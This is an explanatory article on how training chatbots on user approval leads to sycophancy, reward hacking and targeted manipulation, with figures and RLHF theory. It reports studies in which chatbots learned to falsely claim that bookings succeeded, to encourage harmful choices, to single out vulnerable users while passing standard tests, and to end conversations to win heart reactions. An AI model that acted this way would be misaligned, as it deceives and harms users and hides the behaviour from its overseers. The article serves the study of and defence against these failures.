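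A bias in users' ratings does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and had the reward model choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not reduce the share of chosen replies that were disempowering, but it did not raise it much either.

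### Meta trains a chatbot on heart reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of what happens when a company trains a model on its users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used heart reactions from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Users can hold down a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. They counted a new user as retained if the person was active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being retained. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for differences such as how many prompts people sent on their first day,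 but it can't show that hearts, or the replies that received them, caused anyone to stay.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%.

They then checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. For each version, they compared its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with how heart reactions had changed in a live test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals.

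The researchers trained three versions of one of Meta's Llama 3 language models, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They gave predicted hearts a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. This reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight in the baseline to 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one.

**The live test.** Meta gave the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

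| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were still rare even for the aggressive version, which got about 1,280 per million replies, up from about 1,000. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

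The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When a user said thanks, the baseline version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a heart-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye after every message. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, so training made the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving.

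Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But "bye" was nearly three times as common in the moderate version, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward hacking was probably present at the lower weight too, but too weak to notice when reading the replies.

The paper describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how much worse the answers were for users. The safety figures come from prompts designed to provoke bad replies, so they don't measure how often bad replies occur in ordinary chats.

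In this case, the reward model still predicted hearts during training, and versions with higher predicted hearts did get more hearts from real people. But hearts no longer rose with helpfulness. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues had generally found that the two rose together.

One proposed fix, untested at the time, is to reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. Trying several weights and keeping the one on hearts low worked in practice.

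### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Meta's chatbot mostly learned to be cheerful and to say goodbye. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can produce much worse behaviour. They used simulated users because trying this on real people would have been unethical.

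A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot, a small Llama 3 model, toward replies that got high ratings and away from replies that got low ones. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process. There were four settings:

- **Therapy-style chats.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
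- **Booking a trip.** The booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot told them so. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going.
- **Advice about a risky choice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
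- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

The original model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Nobody showed it how to manipulate. Its replies varied at random, the slightly more indulgent ones got better ratings, and each round of training started from the model the previous round had produced. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

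Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because a chatbot that treats the two groups differently gets good ratings from both. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been about 10 million people.

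#### Remedies that failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political chats, the filter recognised most of the bad replies, yet the chatbot still learned harmful habits from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began nudging people not to travel, which is harder to catch because a remark about bad weather in New York could be honest advice.

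Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. The test prompts did not contain the personal details that triggered the bad behaviour.

#### Evidence since 2024

These experiments show what can happen when approval is the only reward and some users approve of harmful responses. A real company would normally also use other rewards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their risky-choice setting was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user.

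Later work supports some of their assumptions. The Claude users who gave thumbs-ups after adopting false beliefs show that some real people reward harmful replies. Chatbots also respond to clues about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a description of the user came just before the question.

Meta's study is the closest real-world comparison, and its results were much milder. Meta also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave hearts less than a quarter of the weight, which probably helped. But it reported averages over all users or broad types of conversation, which could easily hide bad behaviour toward a small group. None of these studies found a deployed chatbot that had learned from ratings to single out vulnerable people.

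### Thumbs, hearts, conversation length and return visits

Companies can measure approval in several ways, and each misses something different.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The minority of users who choose to rate | During or just after a conversation | Whether the advice worked, and what everyone else thought |
| Heart | Users who feel warmly about a reply, often in emotional chats | Often as they leave | Dissatisfaction and most factual errors |
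| Conversation length | Every user, without intending to | During a conversation | Whether the person was absorbed, getting help or stuck |
| Return rate | Every user, without intending to | Days or weeks later | Why the person came back, and which replies mattered |

The signal a chatbot is trained on affects which bad habits it is likely to learn. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot end conversations early and ask fewer questions. Training on conversation length would presumably do the opposite, since an easy way to prolong a chat is to end every reply with a question.

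Conversation length is also a poor guide to what people think of a chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants exchanged slightly more messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 on average) than with the most sycophantic one (3.28), even though they rated the objective one lower.

OpenAI argues that return visits are a better measure. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the rollback, the company said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, because people often spend less time in ChatGPT when they get what they came for. The company does track whether people come back over days, weeks and months, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It added that people who get real help will want to keep subscribing.

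This argument is reasonable because data on return visits covers the many people who never rate anything, and people decide whether to return after bad advice has had time to have consequences. If an employer rejects someone whose cover letter ChatGPT called perfect, that person may stop asking ChatGPT about cover letters.

Training on user approval only works if people can tell whether the chatbot helped them. On decisions about money and similar matters, they apparently can to some extent, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were somewhat less willing to reuse the more sycophantic chatbot. On personal problems, however, Cheng and colleagues' participants were keener to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair a relationship. Both experiments measured what people said or chose within a single session, so neither shows who would have come back a month later.

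Some people also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and who came back compulsively after saying they would manage alone. They were a small minority, but a developer who measures satisfaction by return rate would count them as satisfied.

The April 2025 update is the clearest counterexample: users reportedly came back to it more often, and OpenAI still disowned it.

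Return visits are also hard to use for training because, as Han and colleagues warn, long-term signals such as retention are difficult to predict from individual replies. A company is therefore more likely to train on thumbs or hearts and use return visits to choose between finished versions, much as OpenAI did in April.

OpenAI said in the same post that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not describe these measures. One option would be to ask people a few weeks later how the advice had turned out, then check whether the people it had helped were the ones who kept using the chatbot.

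## How training turns a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour

Raters favour agreement only slightly, but training on their preferences can still change a model a great deal, because it multiplies the odds of a reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic.

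### What training maximises

Developers usually want a model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with, which has normally been through supervised fine-tuning already. For a given prompt, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

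- *x* is the prompt and *y* is a possible reply.
- *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y*, and *π*_base(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gives it.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, and 𝔼 means the average over the replies the trained model would write.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved. It is the average of log(*π*/*π*_base) over the trained model's replies, and it is zero if the two models are identical.
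- *β* is the optimisation pressure. A larger *β* makes the penalty for moving away weaker. (Many papers write the penalty as *β* × KL instead, so a large *β* there means weak pressure.)

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by *e*^(*βr*). Dividing by *Z*, the average of *e*^(*βr*) over the starting model's replies, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

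Substituting the solution *π*\* back into the objective gives (log *Z* − KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*)) / *β*. Training cannot change *Z*, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when *π* equals *π*\*.

Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reply's reward doesn't change the probabilities. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero. In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the model gives each of the replies it could already give. Real training approximates this solution, using limited computing power and a model that can't represent every possible set of probabilities.

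### A worked example

Suppose a user insists that a cover letter has no spelling mistakes, although it misspells the employer's name. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The main reward scores agreement 0.5 below correction, while a reward based on thumbs-ups scores it 1.0 above. The developer keeps the main reward at full strength and adds the thumbs reward with weight *w*, so the net gap in favour of agreement is

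$$\Delta = -0.5 + 1.0\,w$$

If *p* is the rate of agreement before training and *p*′ the rate afterwards, the solution above gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\beta \Delta}$$

Let *β* be 5. At a thumbs weight of 0.3, the gap is −0.2, and agreement falls from 30% to about 14%. At a weight of 0.7, the gap is +0.2, and agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

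| Thumbs weight | Net gap | Agreement after training, *β* = 5 | Agreement after training, *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | 54% | 76% |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | 84% | 98% |

At a weight of 0.3, the developer could easily miss the problem, because the trained model agrees with the false claim less often than the starting model did. But it still agrees about four times as often as it would have without the thumbs reward.

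Stronger optimisation pushes the model's behaviour further in whichever direction the reward already favours. When the weight is below 0.5, it makes the model more honest.

The same arithmetic can explain how several changes that look harmless individually become harmful together. Suppose the developer also tries another new signal, which raises the score of agreement by 0.3. Either addition alone gives a gap of −0.2 and 14% agreement, but together they give a gap of +0.1 and 41% agreement. OpenAI said that each change in its April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own. Their effects may have combined in this way, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check.

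### When a behaviour grows

In the example, all agreeing replies had the same reward. In practice a tactful correction may score well and a curt one badly. Shapira and colleagues proved a result that allows for this. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) measure any behaviour, for instance by being 1 if the reply endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}_{\beta}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

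The left side is the change in the behaviour. Since *Z* is always positive, the behaviour grows exactly when the covariance on the right is positive, which means that the starting model's replies that show the behaviour tend to have a higher *e*^(*βr*). This applies to any behaviour, including the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions.

For a behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, the change equals

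$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) among replies that show the behaviour and *m*₀ is the average among the rest. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. With a gap of +0.2 and *β* = 5, a model that agrees with a false claim 1% of the time goes up to only 2.7%. A model that is sure of its facts is therefore fairly well protected, at least under moderate pressure.

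When the pressure is weak, the group of replies with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are superb and score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15, so weak pressure increases it. Once *β* passes about 1.4, the superb corrections become so common that agreement drops below its starting level. The reverse can also happen if a few flattering replies score extremely well, so a short training run may not show whether a longer one will increase or reduce agreement.

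### How rater bias gets into the reward

The standard way to turn raters' choices between pairs of replies into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds that one reply beats the other. If raters pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the worked example, this gap raised agreement from 30% to 54%.

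The bias enters through pairs that set an agreeing reply against a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing replies shows which of them is better but not whether agreement beats correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure rater bias on a prompt by averaging the log-odds over these mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

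Here *y*₁ is a randomly chosen agreeing reply and *y*₀ a randomly chosen correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data is unlimited, the average reward gap equals *B*. If the reward model fits the raters imperfectly, a positive *B* guarantees a positive average gap only when *B* is large enough to outweigh the error.

Because *B* averages log-odds, agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons, but *B* is about −0.09.

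Raters may favour agreement with the user because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. It would fit the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena voters, who judge replies to their own questions.

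Hiring more raters may not correct a bias in the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree won't remove it.

The reward model can also add errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features that such models tend to overvalue, including sycophancy, length and jargon. Across these features, the model's choice conflicted with that of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. Some of the reward's bias toward agreement may therefore come from how the reward model generalises, even if the raters were unbiased.

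A chatbot may have an incentive to agree with users even when nobody explicitly rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) is a theoretical study of a company that wants its model to look reliable. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, the model can look more reliable by giving answers close to their existing views, which get less scrutiny. The covariance result would still apply, because the reward for looking reliable would favour agreement. Removing explicit rewards for agreement from training would leave this incentive in place.

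### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models lean toward agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a model instructed to support the user generated 64 replies, and one instructed to correct the user generated another 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the supportive replies had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

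So the rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions were common. The exact percentage is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. A reward model might have preferred the agreeing replies for their encouraging tone or their length, which the researchers did not control for. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no mistake to correct. Companies often use larger reward models than these, trained on private data.

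The researchers then used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes *N* replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This applies optimisation pressure without any training, and the pressure increases with *N*. As *N* grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward tended to favour agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

This is what the theory predicts, but using the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the replies did not guarantee the result. The reward model sorted the prompts using replies from a different model, which had been explicitly told to agree or disagree. The tilt measured on those replies still predicted what happened to ordinary replies.

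The evidence from actual training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. A single comparison can't show that the reward gap caused the increase, and any sycophancy the model already had must have come from another source.

### Over-optimisation

Even if raters have no bias toward agreement, a reward model only approximates their preferences. Optimising hard enough against any approximation tends to exploit its errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *over-optimisation*.

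The classic measurement of this effect comes from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to track the language model's true quality.

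The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data it learned from. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-*n*, true quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1).

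Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising KL worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the trade-off between true quality and distance, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

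These curves may not reveal sycophancy, because the gold model stands for what raters prefer. If raters like flattery, flattery raises the gold score too. More comparisons can reduce over-optimisation, but they cannot remove a bias that the raters share. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT was probably not a case of over-optimisation in this sense, since live users preferred it to its predecessor.

#### Later work on the curve

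Several studies have found the same rise and fall in other settings or explained why it occurs. Some companies train directly on pairs of replies without building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as a proxy for true quality.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The reply with the highest score out of thousands has probably been overrated too. They proved that, under best-of-*n*, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* increases, so it can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move steadily up or down.

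Errors in the reward for the highest-scoring replies largely determine what happens as training moves a model far from its starting point. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated that if the reward is inaccurate for these replies, performance can look acceptable at first and then collapse as training continues to move the model away. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. Some models could then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested did not appear to have errors of this kind.

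How far a developer can safely go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further from the starting model gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but very slowly: if the formula held exactly, doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

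Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. For their smallest reward models, log *M* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used a large reward model in place of people, and reweighted or selected existing replies rather than training a model.

#### Repeated updates

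Companies can collect new ratings after each update and train a new reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with small models. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models were trained on more of the latest model's replies. Keeping the ratings from every round helped most. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

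The model each round starts from also matters. Wolf and colleagues found that going back to the original fine-tuned model was safer, while models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The training formula suggests that a shared rater bias would build up in the same way. If each update starts from the last one and the reward gap stays at +0.2, then at *β* = 5 agreement rises from 30% to 54% after one update and 76% after two. The penalty keeps each updated model fairly close to the previous one but doesn't limit the total distance from the original.

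### Penalising agreement

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The correction applies only to prompts where the user is wrong. *A* is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(*βr*) for agreeing and correcting replies. In the worked example with a thumbs weight of 0.7, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%.

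This penalty produces the model closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of the other benefits of training. But it only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a developer who thinks 30% is already too high needs a larger penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, and Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average.

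The main difficulty is building a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply their opinions rather than state them, and it can be hard to tell a neutral reply from a mild endorsement. During training, the model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer also has to know which claims are false, because penalising agreement with true ones would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

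Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and selected the best of up to 32 replies.

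More selection made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the corrected one. This shows that the penalty can work on a narrow task under fairly light pressure. It doesn't show that the probe would still work during full training, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

Later results are less encouraging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models they examined, including a leading one. They tried to remove several biases by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each one and deleting it. This worked for biases involving length and expressions of uncertainty, but sycophancy was too entangled with other things to remove this way.

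A penalty can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long replies. The replies became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered open-ended trivia questions less accurately. Neither problem appeared in the same training without the penalty.

Developers can easily miss a substitution like this if they test the corrected reward only on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such tests cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. Developers have to examine the replies a model produces after it has been optimised against the corrected reward, and check them for several biases at once. None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had enough evidence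 to show that it removed a bias rather than moved it.

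## Where in training sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People like agreement, so a model trained on what people like learns to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers often repeat this explanation but rarely check whether the model was already sycophantic before preference training began. Several groups checked in 2026 and mostly found that their models were already sycophantic, although preference training sometimes made the sycophancy much worse.

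The dispute is older than these studies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and others, which found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a blogger known as nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

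Settling where in training sycophancy comes from requires a checkpoint from every stage, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish. The researchers therefore used open models whose developers publish them. These models typically start as a base model, then go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. Some then get a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

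### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used three benchmarks:

- **Pushback.** The user disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question and proposes a wrong one, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
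- **Opinions.** The user describes their views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often it picks the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
- **Advice.** People ask for personal advice or describe a conflict. Another model judges whether the reply validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of the problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
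|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
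| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training because it includes agreement already present in the base model. Tülu 3's opinion score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

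OLMo 3 fits the paper's conclusion worst. All three of its scores rose during preference training, and its opinion score rose another 11.7 points in the final round of reinforcement learning. That round rewarded checkable answers, and it is unclear why this would make a model agree with people's politics.

Some components of OLMo 3's advice score also changed more than the average. When replying to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, the model validated the poster in 74% of replies after SFT and 88% after preference training. The share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%, but the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%.

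Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets were all used for SFT.

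This part of the evidence is weak. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer weighing his cows, which contains no flattery. High-scoring examples tended to contain cheerful words and named people, so the measure may partly reflect style. In all three families, the preferred replies in the preference data also scored slightly higher than the rejected ones, which is consistent with the usual explanation.

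### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for behaviours that may have different origins. Yao and colleagues separated two of them in 13 checkpoints from five *lineages*, each a base model and the versions trained from it. In one test, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the model answered first and the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

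For claims in the prompt, they measured how far the claim moved the model as well as whether its answer changed:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers' log probabilities. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The gap is log 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 is enough to change the answer. If the probabilities are 95% and 1%, the gap is about 4.6, and the same push isn't enough to change the answer.

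Post-training made the gap between the models' first and second choices of answer roughly 2 to 20 times larger. A released model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if a user's claim shifts both models' preferences by the same amount.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. They made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets, and the base model and the released model trained from it showed the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the shift wasn't deference.

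Faced with objections in conversation, however, the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did. Released models dropped more than half of their least certain answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. The tendency to give up correct answers was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

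The contrast was less clear when the objection named another answer. Post-trained models then switched 61 to 100% of the time, but Llama 3.1's base model also switched about half the time.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about claims in the prompt. They gave models questions with misleading cues, such as a user's guess or worked examples with wrong answers. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the suggested answer at most 4% as often as the released version. During supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's switching rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% on questions it had answered correctly without the cue.

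Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because Gupta and colleagues counted changed answers without measuring the push. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Yao and colleagues' own single-prompt tests the base models generally changed their answers more often than the released ones. The choice of models probably isn't the reason either, since the studies share four model families. Despite the disagreement, neither study supports the idea that sycophancy first appears in preference training.

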